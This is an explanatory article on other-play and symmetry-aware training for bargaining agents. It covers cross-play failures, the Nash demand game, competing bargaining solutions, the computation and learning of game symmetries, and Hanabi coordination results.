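# Other-play and symmetry-aware training for bargaining agents that learn rival conventions

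## How separately trained bargainers come to disagree

Other-play trains artificial agents to cooperate with partners they have never met. Each agent practises with randomly relabelled versions of its training partner, which keeps it from relying on habits the pair happened to develop together. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the method for games in which all players share one goal. Bargaining is harder because both sides want a deal but prefer different ones, and some of their differences have nothing to do with labels.

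*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) describes two companies that each train a system to negotiate on their behalf. The companies train their systems separately and offline, and the two systems first meet after deployment. Each company may test its negotiator thoroughly, find that it reaches an efficient agreement every time, and still have no warning that the two negotiators could fail to agree with each other.

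The disagreement starts with self-play, the usual way of training bargaining agents, in which one learning algorithm controls both sides and improves them together. Self-play has produced superhuman programs for chess, Go and poker, where an eccentric style does no harm because the aim is to beat the other player, but such a style is harmful when the aim is to coordinate. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of robots that must swerve to avoid each other. Each training run settles at random on left or right, so robots from the same run pass safely, while robots from different runs crash half the time.

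Researchers therefore report two scores. The self-play score is what an agent earns with its own training partner, and the cross-play score is what agents from separate runs earn together. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, write the cross-play score of two runs A and B as

½ [ J(A₁, B₂) + J(B₁, A₂) ],

where J(A₁, B₂) is the average return when run A supplies player 1 and run B supplies player 2. The formula covers both seatings because the two roles may differ, as a buyer's differs from a seller's. In a cooperative game J is a reward that everyone shares. Bargainers have a payoff each, so the total of the two will stand in for J here.

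A large gap between the scores is a sign that the runs have learned different conventions, which are ways to coordinate that work only if both sides follow the same one. *ConventionPlay* (2026) defines this precisely. Two policies (an agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions) belong to the same convention if pairing them lowers the score by at most a small amount ε relative to the weaker of their self-play scores. Policies from different conventions lose at least δ when paired, where δ is larger than ε. Two incompatible conventions can have identical self-play scores, in which case self-play testing cannot distinguish them.

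Separately trained agents do not always clash. In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026), driving agents from five independent runs did about as well with agents from other runs as with agents from their own. A clash can arise only when the game allows more than one convention, and bargaining allows many.

### The demand game

Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, treated bargaining as any situation in which two people can "collaborate for mutual benefit in more than one way". He reduced it to a set of feasible payoff pairs and a disagreement point, which is the pair of payoffs the two sides receive if bargaining fails. The set is convex because the parties can draw lots between two agreements, so any average of two feasible pairs is also feasible.

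*Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1953) later modeled bargaining as a game with explicit moves, now known as the demand game. Both sides simultaneously name the share they want. They get what they asked for if the two demands are jointly feasible, and otherwise both get the disagreement payoff.

Suppose two players are dividing 100 units, each gets zero if they disagree, and player 2 demands 30. Player 1 then does best by demanding exactly 70, because demanding 71 breaks the deal and leaves player 1 with nothing, while demanding 69 gives up a unit. Player 2 likewise does best by demanding 30 when player 1 demands 70, so (70, 30) is an equilibrium, meaning neither side gains by changing only its own demand. The same argument works for (50, 50), (90, 10) and every other efficient split, meaning every split that cannot give one side more without giving the other less. Binmore, Osborne and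 Rubinstein (1989), in *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*, add that all the remaining equilibria end in disagreement. For instance, if both sides demand more than 100, neither can make a deal possible by changing only its own demand.

A learning algorithm can stop at different points on this line of efficient splits depending on where it starts. For example, a crude learner might raise both demands at the same rate for as long as they remain compatible. Opening demands of 60 and 20 would rise to 70 and 30, while opening demands of 40 and 30 would rise to 55 and 45. Both runs collect all 100 units in self-play. If the runs exchange partners, one pairing has demands of 70 and 45, which fail because they exceed 100. The other has demands of 55 and 30, which succeed but leave 15 units unclaimed.

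Nash knew that his game had, in general, an "infinite number of inequivalent equilibrium points", and he proposed a way to choose among them. He made the players slightly unsure how much there is to divide, so that demands close to the limit succeed only with some probability p. Player 1 then chooses x₁ to maximise x₁·p, and player 2 chooses x₂ to maximise x₂·p, so each weighs a larger share against a larger risk of getting nothing. The pair of demands that maximises x₁·x₂·p meets both conditions. As the uncertainty shrinks to zero, any equilibrium in which agreement remains possible approaches the split that maximises x₁·x₂.

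*Nash Smoothing on the Test Bench* (Duman and Trockel, 2020) gives a reason to doubt that a little noise in training would lead every run to the same split. When the uncertainty weighs more heavily on one player's payoff than on the other's, an unequal split survives instead. Where the boundary of the feasible set is smooth, every efficient split that leaves both sides with something survives under exactly one such weighting, so noise can select a split, but which one depends on how the noise is weighted.

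### Four rules and a capped pie

A developer can decide beforehand which outcomes count as fair and train its agent towards them, rather than leave the choice to chance. Economists express such standards as bargaining solutions, rules that pick one outcome given the feasible payoffs and the disagreement point. Machine learning researchers often express them as welfare functions, which score an outcome for both sides together. Four of these standards come up repeatedly, and a small example helps to tell them apart.

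In the capped pie, two players divide 100 units, but player 2 gains nothing from units beyond the first 50, perhaps because it is a buyer with a small warehouse. The feasible payoffs satisfy 0 ≤ x₁ ≤ 100, 0 ≤ x₂ ≤ 50 and x₁ + x₂ ≤ 100, and both players get 0 if they disagree. In the table, d₁ and d₂ are the disagreement payoffs, and a₁ and a₂ are the highest payoffs each player could get without giving the other less than its disagreement payoff.

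| Rule | Outcome it picks | In the capped pie |
|---|---|---|
| Nash | the maximum of (x₁ − d₁)(x₂ − d₂) | (50, 50) |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | the efficient outcome where (x₁ − d₁)/(a₁ − d₁) = (x₂ − d₂)/(a₂ − d₂) | (66.7, 33.3) |
| Egalitarian | the maximum of the smaller gain, min(x₁ − d₁, x₂ − d₂) | (50, 50) |
| Utilitarian | the maximum of x₁ + x₂ | any efficient split |

The product of the payoffs along the line x₁ + x₂ = 100 is largest when each player gets 50, which is the most player 2 can receive. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution compares each player's gain with the most that player could get, which is 100 for player 1 and 50 for player 2. It gives player 1 twice as much as player 2, so each gets two thirds of its maximum gain. The utilitarian rule does not select a single split, because every efficient split adds up to 100.

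Which rules coincide depends on the game. Stastny and colleagues discuss a game in which the two sides can coordinate on payoffs of (4, 1) or (2, 2), and otherwise get nothing. The utilitarian rule picks (4, 1) and the egalitarian rule picks (2, 2), while a fair coin toss between the two, worth (3, 1.5) on average, maximises the Nash product. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is also (3, 1.5), since that gives each side three quarters of its best payoff. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions therefore coincide here, although they differ in the capped pie, and the two rules that coincide in the capped pie differ here.

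The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions are both efficient, and both give the players equal payoffs when the problem is symmetric between them. Neither depends on the units of measurement, so multiplying one player's payoffs by ten multiplies that player's answer by ten and changes nothing else. They differ in their fourth axiom. Nash used independence of irrelevant alternatives, which requires the choice to stay the same if some options disappear and the chosen outcome is still feasible. He proved that only the product rule satisfies all four axioms. In *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975) replaced independence with monotonicity and proved that their four axioms also leave exactly one solution. As Demuynck (2026) states it in *Bargaining Solutions*, monotonicity requires that if the feasible set grows while each side's best possible payoff stays the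 same, neither side ends up with less.

Without the cap, the pie of 100 units is symmetric, so both rules give (50, 50). The cap removes only outcomes in which player 2 gets more than 50. The even split is still available, so independence requires the players to keep it.

A defender of monotonicity would start from a different symmetric problem, with a smaller feasible set whose corners are (0, 0), (100, 0), (66.7, 33.3) and (0, 50). The set is symmetric when each payoff is measured as a fraction of that player's maximum, because the corners become (0, 0), (1, 0), (⅔, ⅔) and (0, 1). Both rules therefore give (66.7, 33.3) in the original units. Adding the options that turn this set into the capped pie leaves the best possible payoffs at 100 and 50, so under monotonicity neither player may lose. But (66.7, 33.3) is still efficient in the larger set, meaning neither player can gain without the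 other losing, so monotonicity requires the answer to stay there. The Nash solution instead moves to (50, 50), and player 1 loses 16.7 units because more options became available.

Neither argument contains a mistake. Rachmilevitch points out in *Bridging the Gap between the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky Bargaining Solutions* that no rule with the three shared properties can satisfy both independence and monotonicity, so anyone who finds both arguments persuasive has to give up at least one of these properties.

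The egalitarian rule satisfies both independence and monotonicity but is sensitive to units, according to *Multi-agent learning in mixed-motive coordination problems* by Stastny, Treutlein and colleagues. Recording player 2's payoff in half-units, so that its maximum is 100 instead of 50, moves the egalitarian split from (50, 50) to (66.7, 33.3) in the original units. Rachmilevitch (2012), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, traces this sensitivity to an old division in bargaining theory. The egalitarian and utilitarian rules require payoff numbers to have a concrete meaning that makes them comparable between people, while the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules do not. This difference matters in practice for trained agents because a developer sets the scale of their rewards and may do so for reasons unrelated to fairness.

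### When the two rules meet

Suppose one developer trains its agent towards the Nash solution and another trains its agent towards the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. Both agents learn to play either seat, and then they bargain over the capped pie in the demand game.

| Player 1's rule | Player 2's rule | Demands | Payoffs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | Nash | 50 and 50 | (50, 50) | 100 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | Kalai–Smorodinsky | 66.7 and 33.3 | (66.7, 33.3) | 100 |
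| Kalai–Smorodinsky | Nash | 66.7 and 50 | (0, 0) | 0 |
| Nash | Kalai–Smorodinsky | 50 and 33.3 | (50, 33.3) | 83.3 |

In one mixed pairing, the demands add up to 116.7, so the deal fails and neither side gets anything. In the other, they add up to 83.3, so both sides get what they asked for and 16.7 units go unclaimed. The total payoff averages 41.7 across the two pairings, compared with 100 in self-play.

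Both developers lose when their agents play each other, though not equally. In self-play, each agent averages 50 over the two seats. Against the other, the Nash agent earns 50 as player 1 and nothing as player 2, an average of 25. The Kalai–Smorodinsky agent earns nothing as player 1 and 33.3 as player 2, an average of 16.7. Each agent demands only what is fair under its own rule, so greed does not explain the losses.

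The successful pairing is also unstable, because either side could raise its demand by 16.7 and take the unclaimed units. If both did so, they would demand 66.7 and 50, and would be back at the pairing in which neither side gets anything. Stastny, Treutlein and colleagues compare agents of this kind to a house buyer, described in an essay by the economist Thomas Schelling, who is authorised by a board to spend at most $16,000. The buyer does well if the seller knows about this limit and is still free to adjust. If the seller has already made a binding commitment to $19,000, there is no sale, even if both would have preferred one. A fixed policy in a one-shot demand game is the same sort of commitment, and each developer makes it without knowing what the other has done.

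### Three sources of disagreement

Sometimes the runs differ only in arbitrary labels. Suppose the pie consists of two identical items, one on the left and one on the right. In one run player 1 learns to take the left item and player 2 the right, and in another run they learn the reverse. If player 1 from the first run plays with player 2 from the second, both reach for the left item. Swapping the names "left" and "right" turns one convention into the other and changes nobody's payoff. Hu and colleagues illustrate the same problem with a game of ten levers, in which two strangers earn a point if they pull the same one. When all ten levers are alike, the strangers can do no better than choose at random, which succeeds one time in ten.

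In other cases, one training objective has several equilibria that are not renamings of each other. For example, the crude learner reached (70, 30) in one run and (55, 45) in another. Those splits give the players different amounts, and no renaming of actions turns one into the other. The problem is clearest when two developers both train on the total payoff in the capped pie, since every efficient split earns the maximum score of 100 and the objective does not favor one over another.

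Finally, the developers may have trained their agents towards different objectives. Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues call this normative disagreement, in which the principals hold different but reasonable views of what is fair and their agents inherit them. It can arise without any randomness in training, and it can lower payoffs just as much. In their cross-play experiments, agents with different welfare functions earned nothing together.

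Different objectives are also the easiest source of disagreement to miss. Wolski and colleagues observe that researchers have usually tested coordination by training a single implementation several times with different random seeds, which fix the chance elements of a run, so all the agents in a test share one objective. In the capped pie, every successful run of the Nash developer's code would produce an agent that demands 50 in either seat. Every successful run of the other developer's code would produce one that demands 66.7 as player 1 and 33.3 as player 2. Each developer would measure a perfect cross-play score of 100 among its own agents, but pairing one developer's agents with the other's would yield an average of 41.7.

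## Finding the symmetries of a bargaining game

Other-play trains each agent with relabeled versions of its partner, so a developer first needs a list of the relabelings that leave the game unchanged. This list is easy to write for a row of identical levers, but for a bargaining game it depends on how the developer records the two sides' payoffs, so two careful developers can produce different lists for the same negotiation.

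### Isomorphisms and automorphisms

In a small lever game, two players each pull lever 1 or lever 2. They earn 1 if they pull the same lever and −1 if they do not. Swapping the names of only player 2's levers gives a game in which the players earn 1 when their lever numbers differ. A relabeling like this, which describes the same problem under different names, is an isomorphism. Swapping the names for both players turns (1, 1) into (2, 2), which also earns the players 1, and leaves the whole reward table unchanged. An isomorphism from a game to itself is an automorphism, or symmetry, and only automorphisms belong on the developer's list.

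*A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* defines these terms for games that may last several rounds and in which agents may see only part of the situation. An isomorphism f from game D to game E matches up their agents, their states, and each agent's actions and observations, one to one. It also preserves four things, for every state s, next state s′, combination of actions a and combination of observations o:

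- the chance of moving to each state: P_D(s′ | s, a) = P_E(f(s′) | f(s), f(a))
- the chance of each observation: O_D(o | s, a) = O_E(f(o) | f(s), f(a))
- the reward: R_D(s, a) = R_E(f(s), f(a))
- the chance of starting in each state: b_D(s) = b_E(f(s))

The same map also converts policies for D into policies for E. If f sends agent i to agent j, agent j translates its history back into the old names, finds the action agent i would have taken, and translates that action into the new names. The relabelled team has the same expected return in E as the original team in D.

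Hu and colleagues used a narrower definition when they introduced other-play. It requires all agents to have the same actions and observations, applies the same relabeling to every agent, and never swaps agents. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) allows a separate relabeling for each agent's actions, but it doesn't swap agents either.

### Swapping the bargainers

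The definition above assumes one reward that everyone shares. Bargainers have a payoff each, and a symmetry has to keep track of whose payoff is whose. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Computing Game Symmetries and Equilibria That Respect Them*, use a definition that Nash gave in 1951. If the relabeling f puts player j in player i's place, then

uᵢ(a) = uⱼ(f(a))

for every combination of actions a. In words, player j must earn from the relabelled actions what player i earned from the original ones.

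Swapping the players may be a symmetry of a game only if we also relabel some actions. In Matching Pennies, each player shows heads or tails, and player 1 wins if the coins match while player 2 wins if they differ. The two positions are equally good, but swapping only the players would give player 2 the win for matching coins. Also swapping the heads and tails labels for one player corrects this. Ham (2013), in *Notions of Symmetry for Finite Strategic-Form Games*, uses this example to argue against definitions of symmetry that treat identically named actions as equivalent.

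Without player swaps, other-play in the uncapped demand game is the same as self-play. Each player demands a whole number of units, from 0 to 100, of a 100-unit pie. Each demand pays a different amount when it succeeds, so no two demands can be exchanged, and the only relabeling left is the one that changes nothing. Allowing the players to swap roles adds one symmetry, which exchanges the split (70, 30) with (30, 70), for example. The only efficient split it leaves unchanged is (50, 50).

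For negotiations with several rounds, the two definitions combine. The relabeling preserves transitions, observations and starting states, and each player's reward moves with that player to its new position. *On Symmetry for Characterizing Agent Heterogeneity in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes earlier work by Kang and Kim on symmetries of this kind.

How a developer represents a multi-round game can also create too many symmetries. Suppose two players choose among ten identical levers twice, and each sees the other's choice after the first round. If they match, the sensible plan is to pull the same lever again. Harsanyi and Selten's standard form, an older way of representing games, treats each decision point as a separate agent with its own action names, so it permits different relabelings in the two rounds. The players then can't identify the same lever across rounds and have to choose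 at random both times. Bargainers in this form could not build on an earlier agreement, so other-play should keep the same relabeling throughout an episode.

### The cost of the search

A developer could in principle try every relabeling. If the two players have m₁ and m₂ actions, there are at most 2 × m₁! × m₂! relabelings. This limit is 8 when each player has two actions, but it has more than 300 digits when each player can make 101 different demands.

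Tewolde and colleagues use a better method, which turns the game into a network with a node for each player, each action and each combination of actions. They connect players to their actions, actions to the combinations that contain them, and players to combinations, labelling each connection between a player and a combination with the player's payoff. The symmetries of the game are then the ways of renaming the nodes that leave every connection and label unchanged.

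Finding a game's symmetries is closely related to the graph isomorphism problem, which asks whether two networks are identical apart from the names of their nodes. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* notes that finding these symmetries, called automorphisms, is graph-isomorphism-complete, meaning that an efficient method for either problem would give one for the other. For games in which each player has its own payoffs, Tewolde and colleagues proved that deciding whether any symmetry swaps players is also graph-isomorphism-complete, even with only two players. They also proved that finding a set of symmetries that generates all the others is equally hard.

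"Hard" here has a milder meaning than it often does in computer science. When Tewolde and colleagues wrote, there was no known algorithm for graph isomorphism whose running time grows only polynomially with the size of the network, though Babai's 2016 algorithm comes close. Most experts also doubted that the problem is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as a large family of notoriously difficult problems.

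This difficulty does not arise in many bargaining games. The search takes polynomial time if the number of actions per player stays below a fixed limit, or if the developer considers only player swaps that leave action names unchanged. Checking such swaps is enough for the uncapped demand game. A program can exchange the rows and columns of player 2's payoff table and compare the result with player 1's table, which takes 10,201 comparisons. Long negotiations are harder because a table of complete strategies grows very quickly with the number of rounds. Tewolde and colleagues leave games in other forms, including many multi-round games, as an open problem.

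### Learning the symmetries from trained agents

A developer who cannot work out the symmetries may be able to learn them. Bullard, Kiela and colleagues (2021), in *Quasi-Equivalence Discovery for Zero-Shot Emergent Communication*, start from the observation that relabeling an optimal policy by a symmetry gives another optimal policy. Separate training runs should therefore produce relabelled versions of each other, and comparing the runs may reveal the relabelings. Their algorithm repeats three steps:

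1. Train several teams with other-play, using the relabelings found so far. The first round has none, so it amounts to self-play.
2. For each pair of teams, search for the relabeling of actions and observations that brings one team's policy closest to the other's.
3. Keep the relabeling if the remaining difference is small enough.

The algorithm stops when teams do about as well in cross-play as in self-play.

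The test was a communication game. A sender is given one of five goals and chooses one of 17 movements to communicate it, and a receiver guesses the goal from the movement. Some goals come up more often than others, and some movements use more energy, so a good code uses low-energy movements for common goals. One movement uses the least energy, and the other 16 fall into four groups of four, with equal energy use within each group. Each self-play run chooses arbitrarily among the movements in a group, so partners from other runs cannot tell which goal the chosen movement stands for.

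Self-play agents scored 0.24 in cross-play, or 0.57 when the researchers kept only the best runs. Agents trained with learned symmetries scored 0.93, the same as agents given the correct symmetries in advance. Removing the costs, the uneven frequencies, or both lowered the learned-symmetry agents' score to between 0.20 and 0.27, because there was no longer a way to tell from the game which movement should stand for which goal.

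When applied to bargainers, the method may accept relabelings that are not symmetries of the game, a risk that the communication game did not test. The earlier runs settled on (70, 30) and (55, 45). Swapping the names 70 and 55, and the names 30 and 45, turns the first run's policy into exactly the second's. The algorithm would accept this relabeling because it compares policies, not payoffs. But the relabeling does not preserve the demand game's payoffs, since it turns the compatible demands 55 and 30 into 70 and 45, which add up to more than 100.

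Bullard and colleagues warn that their method can infer wrong equivalences from poorly trained policies. In the demand game, it can make this mistake even when every run earns the maximum total, because some of the game's optimal policies are not related by any symmetry. A developer can guard against this by checking each learned relabeling against the payoff table, which is easy even when finding a symmetry is hard.

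### Rescaling one player's payoffs

Even a complete search gives an answer only for the payoff numbers the developer supplies. One game from the previous section, which Stastny and colleagues call asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky, is small enough to check by hand. The players get (4, 1) if both choose a Bach concert (B), (2, 2) if both choose a Stravinsky concert (S), and nothing otherwise.

There are eight possible relabelings. One changes nothing, and four swap B and S for only one player, which turns successful meetings into failed ones. The table shows tests of the other three, first with the payoffs as given and then with player 2's payoffs doubled, so that the payoffs for the two meetings are (4, 2) and (2, 4).

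| Relabeling | Payoffs that must be equal | As given | Player 2 doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange B and S for both players | player 1's at B and player 1's at S | 4 and 2: fails | 4 and 2: fails |
| Swap the players | player 1's at B and player 2's at B | 4 and 1: fails | 4 and 2: fails |
| Swap the players and exchange B and S | player 1's at B and player 2's at S; player 2's at B and player 1's at S | 4 and 2, 1 and 2: fails | 4 and 4, 2 and 2: works |

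With the payoffs as given, the game has only the trivial symmetry. Doubling player 2's payoffs adds a symmetry that swaps the players' roles. This symmetry also exchanges the meeting at B, which the utilitarian rule picked in the original units, with the meeting at S, which the egalitarian rule picked.

Doubling does not change how a self-interested player should act. Tewolde (2021), in *Game Transformations That Preserve Nash Equilibria or Best Response Sets*, shows that multiplying a player's payoffs by any positive number leaves its best replies, and the game's equilibria, as they were. Whether the two versions count as the same game therefore depends on what the numbers mean. Ham (2011), in *Some Structure Properties of Finite Normal-Form Games*, separates three standards:

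- A strict isomorphism preserves the payoff numbers themselves. Under this standard the original game has no role swap.
- A cardinal isomorphism preserves each player's preferences, including preferences between lotteries. It allows each player's payoffs to change by a positive factor and a constant, so the role swap exists.
- An ordinal isomorphism preserves only each player's ranking of the definite outcomes. The role swap exists here too, and it would exist for any payoffs, as long as player 1 prefers B, player 2 prefers S, and both prefer either meeting to none.

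The ordinal standard discards information that bargaining needs, because the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions depend on how players value lotteries. The practical choice is therefore between the strict and cardinal standards. Rescaling is legitimate if each number describes only its own player's preferences, as when two companies each score outcomes on their own scale, but not if the numbers share a meaningful unit and the developers care about comparisons in that unit. For example, if both payoffs are in dollars and the aim is to maximise total dollars, doubling one side's payoffs changes the aim.

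Rescaling also does not create a role swap in every game. Suppose the two meetings pay (a, b) and (c, d), with all four numbers positive, and multiply player 2's payoffs by k. The swap requires a = kd and c = kb. Both equations hold for some k only if a/d = c/b, which is the same as

a × b = c × d.

The products of the payoffs at the two meetings must therefore be equal. Here 4 × 1 = 2 × 2, and k is 2. If the second meeting paid (2, 2.1) instead, no factor would work. Tewolde and colleagues leave approximate symmetries to future work, and expected return symmetries are one later attempt to loosen the requirement.

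Whether there is a disagreement about fairness can depend on the choice of units. Stastny and colleagues call a two-player game symmetric if, for every attainable pair of payoffs (a, b), the pair (b, a) is also attainable. They argue that in a symmetric version of Bach or Stravinsky, every impartial welfare function recommends a fair coin toss between the two concerts, if both players can see the coin. The doubled game is symmetric in this sense, and the coin toss gives each player an expected payoff of 3. In the original units, the same coin toss gives (3, 1.5), and a utilitarian would prefer (4, 1).

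### Choosing the training reward

Other-play usually needs a single reward for both agents, so a developer may combine the two payoffs into one number before looking for symmetries. How the payoffs are combined matters as much as the choice of units. The table gives the combined reward at B and at S under three welfare functions, with player 2's payoffs unchanged, doubled and tripled.

| Shared reward | As given: B, S | Player 2 doubled: B, S | Player 2 tripled: B, S |
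|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 5, 4 | 6, 6 | 7, 8 |
| Minimum | 1, 2 | 2, 2 | 3, 2 |
| Product | 4, 4 | 8, 8 | 12, 12 |

In the original units, the sum is higher for B and the minimum is higher for S, so the two concerts are interchangeable only when the reward is the product, which is equal for both. Changing player 2's units multiplies both products by the same factor, so they stay equal. Tripling player 2's payoffs, however, reverses the other two comparisons, making the sum higher for S and the minimum higher for B.

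The product reward creates more symmetries than rescaling does. In the doubled game with separate payoffs, swapping B and S is a symmetry only if the players also swap roles, because player 1 prefers B and player 2 prefers S. When the players share the product as their reward, swapping the concerts alone is a symmetry, because the reward no longer depends on who gains more from which concert, and the game is equivalent to choosing between two identical levers.

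A product calculated after each episode also differs from the Nash product, which multiplies the two players' average payoffs. The fair coin toss has a Nash product of 4.5, compared with 4 for either concert. But every toss leads to one of the concerts, so the average training reward is still 4. Training on the per-episode product therefore doesn't favor the coin toss, even though the Nash solution selects it.

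## Training a bargainer with other-play

Self-play trains the policies for the two seats, π₁ and π₂, to maximise their average return, J(π₁, π₂). Hu and colleagues made one change to this objective. Other-play maximises

E_φ [ J(π₁, φ(π₂)) ],

where φ is a relabeling drawn from the list of the game's symmetries, each with the same chance, and E_φ is the average over these draws. The term φ(π₂) is player 2's policy translated into the new names. A pair of policies that depends on an arbitrary choice does well when φ happens to leave that choice alone and badly otherwise, so its average falls.

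### Why it is enough to relabel one partner

The formula relabels only player 2, but it gives the same score as pairing two agents that have each been randomly and independently relabeled. Hu and colleagues prove this from two facts.

The first is that relabeling both players in the same way does not change J, because a symmetry leaves the game unchanged. So for any symmetry ψ, J(π₁, φ(π₂)) = J(ψ(π₁), ψ(φ(π₂))).

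The second is that following every symmetry on the list with ψ gives back the same list in a different order. If the list contains only "keep" and "swap", for instance, following each with a swap gives "swap" and "keep". When φ is equally likely to be any symmetry, so is the combination of φ and ψ, whatever ψ was. Writing χ for that combination,

E_φ [ J(π₁, φ(π₂)) ]
= E_φ,ψ [ J(ψ(π₁), ψ(φ(π₂))) ]
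= E_ψ,χ [ J(ψ(π₁), χ(π₂)) ].

The two relabelings in the last line are independent. The other-play score of a pair is therefore the return when each player uses a uniform mixture of its relabeled policies, drawing one before the episode and following it throughout.

Hu and colleagues use the result to argue that other-play is the right method for developers who share no names. A learning rule that receives a game without names cannot distinguish one relabelled version of a policy from another, so it must produce all of them equally often. Other-play finds the mixture with the highest return that meets this condition. If one developer uses other-play, the other can do no better than to use it too. Hu and colleagues call this a meta-equilibrium because the developers are choosing learning rules rather than actions.

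The argument assumes that only one policy achieves the best score, and the next section covers the case where several do. The argument also assumes that both developers want to maximise the same J, which is not true of bargainers.

### The lever that self-play never chooses

In a second version of Hu and colleagues' ten-lever game, one lever gives a reward of 0.9 when both players pull it, and each of the other nine still gives 1.

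Self-play settles on one of the nine better levers and earns 1. Agents from separate runs settle on different ones, and they match one time in nine, for an average of 0.11. The symmetries of this game reorder the nine equal levers in every possible way but never move the tenth. If each agent pulls the 0.9 lever with probability q, the other-play score is

0.9q² + (1 − q)²/9.

This is 0.11 when q is 0 and 0.9 when q is 1, so other-play picks the lever with the lower reward. Over 30 training runs, Hu and colleagues' other-play agents earned 0.9 both with their training partners and with partners they had not trained with. Training an agent against a varied population of self-play agents would not have found this solution because, as *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* points out, the best reply to such a population is to choose at random among the nine levers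 that pay 1.

The score is lowest at q ≈ 0.11, and below that point a small increase in q lowers it. An agent that starts by pulling all ten levers equally often has q = 0.1, so a learner that takes only small steps that raise the score could move away from the best answer. Hu and colleagues' agents did learn to choose the 0.9 lever, but a good objective does not guarantee that an algorithm will find its maximum. The same problem arises in bargaining.

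### Running the method

A developer can sample symmetries during training instead of computing the average over all of them. At the start of each episode, each agent draws its own random relabeling. The program translates the agent's observations into the new names and translates its actions back before they take effect. The game doesn't change, so this works with almost any self-play algorithm. The draws must be independent, because two agents with the same relabeling would be training in ordinary self-play.

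Bargaining usually needs symmetries that swap the players, which the original version of other-play leaves out. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* extends the objective to include them. The extended version draws a symmetry separately for each seat. If that symmetry swaps the players, the agent in the seat follows the policy learned for the other seat, with the names translated to match.

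This extension has a technical cost. The best policy may now have to randomise, which some standard algorithms for cooperative games cannot learn. Suppose two firms can each claim or concede a contract. If exactly one claims it, the total payoff is 100. If both claim it they get nothing, and if both concede they share a smaller contract worth 50. Let p be the probability that a firm concedes. When role swaps make the two firms behave alike, the average total is

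200p(1 − p) + 50p² = 200p − 150p²,

which is highest at p = ⅔, where it equals 66.7. A pair of policies that never randomises can produce only p = 0, ½ or 1 after the role swaps, and the best of these scores 62.5.

*A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* therefore uses a policy gradient method, which adjusts the probabilities of actions directly. The program draws the relabelings, plays a batch of episodes and makes the actions that preceded high returns more likely, identifying each action by the name the agent saw. In games where the seats are equivalent, one neural network can play both seats without being told which one it occupies. The two policies are then identical, so the program does not need to swap players.

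### Hanabi

Hu and colleagues tested other-play on Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players can see each other's cards but not their own. Players give each other hints about color or rank and try to play cards in the right order, for a maximum of 25 points. The game ends early, or "bombs out", after three mistakes. Experienced partners give hints meanings beyond their literal content, so many private codes are possible. The five colors are interchangeable, so they can be relabeled in 120 ways.

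The base algorithm was the Simplified Action Decoder (SAD), the strongest learning method for Hanabi at the time. Some agents also had the auxiliary task of predicting whether each of their cards was playable, safe to discard or unknown. Hu and colleagues trained twelve agents with each method, using four network designs and three random seeds.

| Training method | Self-play | Cross-play | Cross-play without the weakest agent |
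|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 | 3.02 |
| SAD with other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 | 18.28 |
| SAD with auxiliary task | 24.09 | 17.65 | 21.09 |
| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 | 22.49 |

Other-play raised cross-play scores while barely lowering self-play scores. The auxiliary task alone raised cross-play scores even more, although it has nothing to do with symmetry. Hu and colleagues suggest that the task leads agents to act on what they can infer about the cards.

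Other-play removed some failures but not all, and those that remained are relevant to bargaining. One SAD agent used a hint about the fifth color to mean "discard your first card", while its partner from another run took it to mean "play your second card". Other-play removed codes like this. But one agent trained with other-play used a hint about any color to mean "play your fifth card". That code treats all the colors alike, so relabeling them doesn't change it. The agents with the simplest networks cooperated almost perfectly across runs, and cross-play scores fell as the networks became more complex and different strategies emerged.

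Hu and colleagues also recruited 20 people from a board game club, who knew Hanabi but were not experts. Each person played one game with an other-play bot and one with a self-play bot, and was told nothing about either. People averaged 15.75 points with the other-play bot and 9.15 with the self-play bot. They bombed out in 45% of games with the other-play bot and 85% with the self-play bot. When different people played the same deck with the two bots, the other-play bot scored higher on 15 decks, tied on 2 and scored lower on 3.

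The self-play bot averaged 20.99 in cross-play with agents that differed from it only in their random seed. Its high score with these near-copies was therefore a poor guide to how it would do with people. The study was small, with a single bot of each kind. Later methods, including entropy regularisation (which rewards an agent for keeping its choices varied), have raised Hanabi cross-play scores further.

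### Dividing an equal pie

In the uncapped pie of 100 units, swapping the players' roles is a symmetry. Suppose agents trained by self-play have learned a convention in which player 1 demands 60 and player 2 demands 40. Under other-play, each agent independently keeps or swaps its role with equal probability.

| Player 1's agent | Player 2's agent | Demands | Total payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| keeps its role | keeps its role | 60 and 40 | 100 |
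| swaps | swaps | 40 and 60 | 100 |
| swaps | keeps its role | 40 and 40 | 80 |
| keeps its role | swaps | 60 and 60 | 0 |

The convention that earned 100 in self-play now averages 70. A split of 50 + k and 50 − k, with k above zero, averages 75 − k/2, so even a 51–49 split averages only 74.5. The 50–50 split still earns 100, because swapping roles does not change what either agent demands.

No other policy does as well as always demanding 50. A policy averages 100 only if every possible pairing of demands adds up to exactly 100. Because roles can be swapped, an agent can meet a partner making the same demand as its own, so that demand must be 50. The even split is also an equilibrium, so neither developer has a reason to abandon it.

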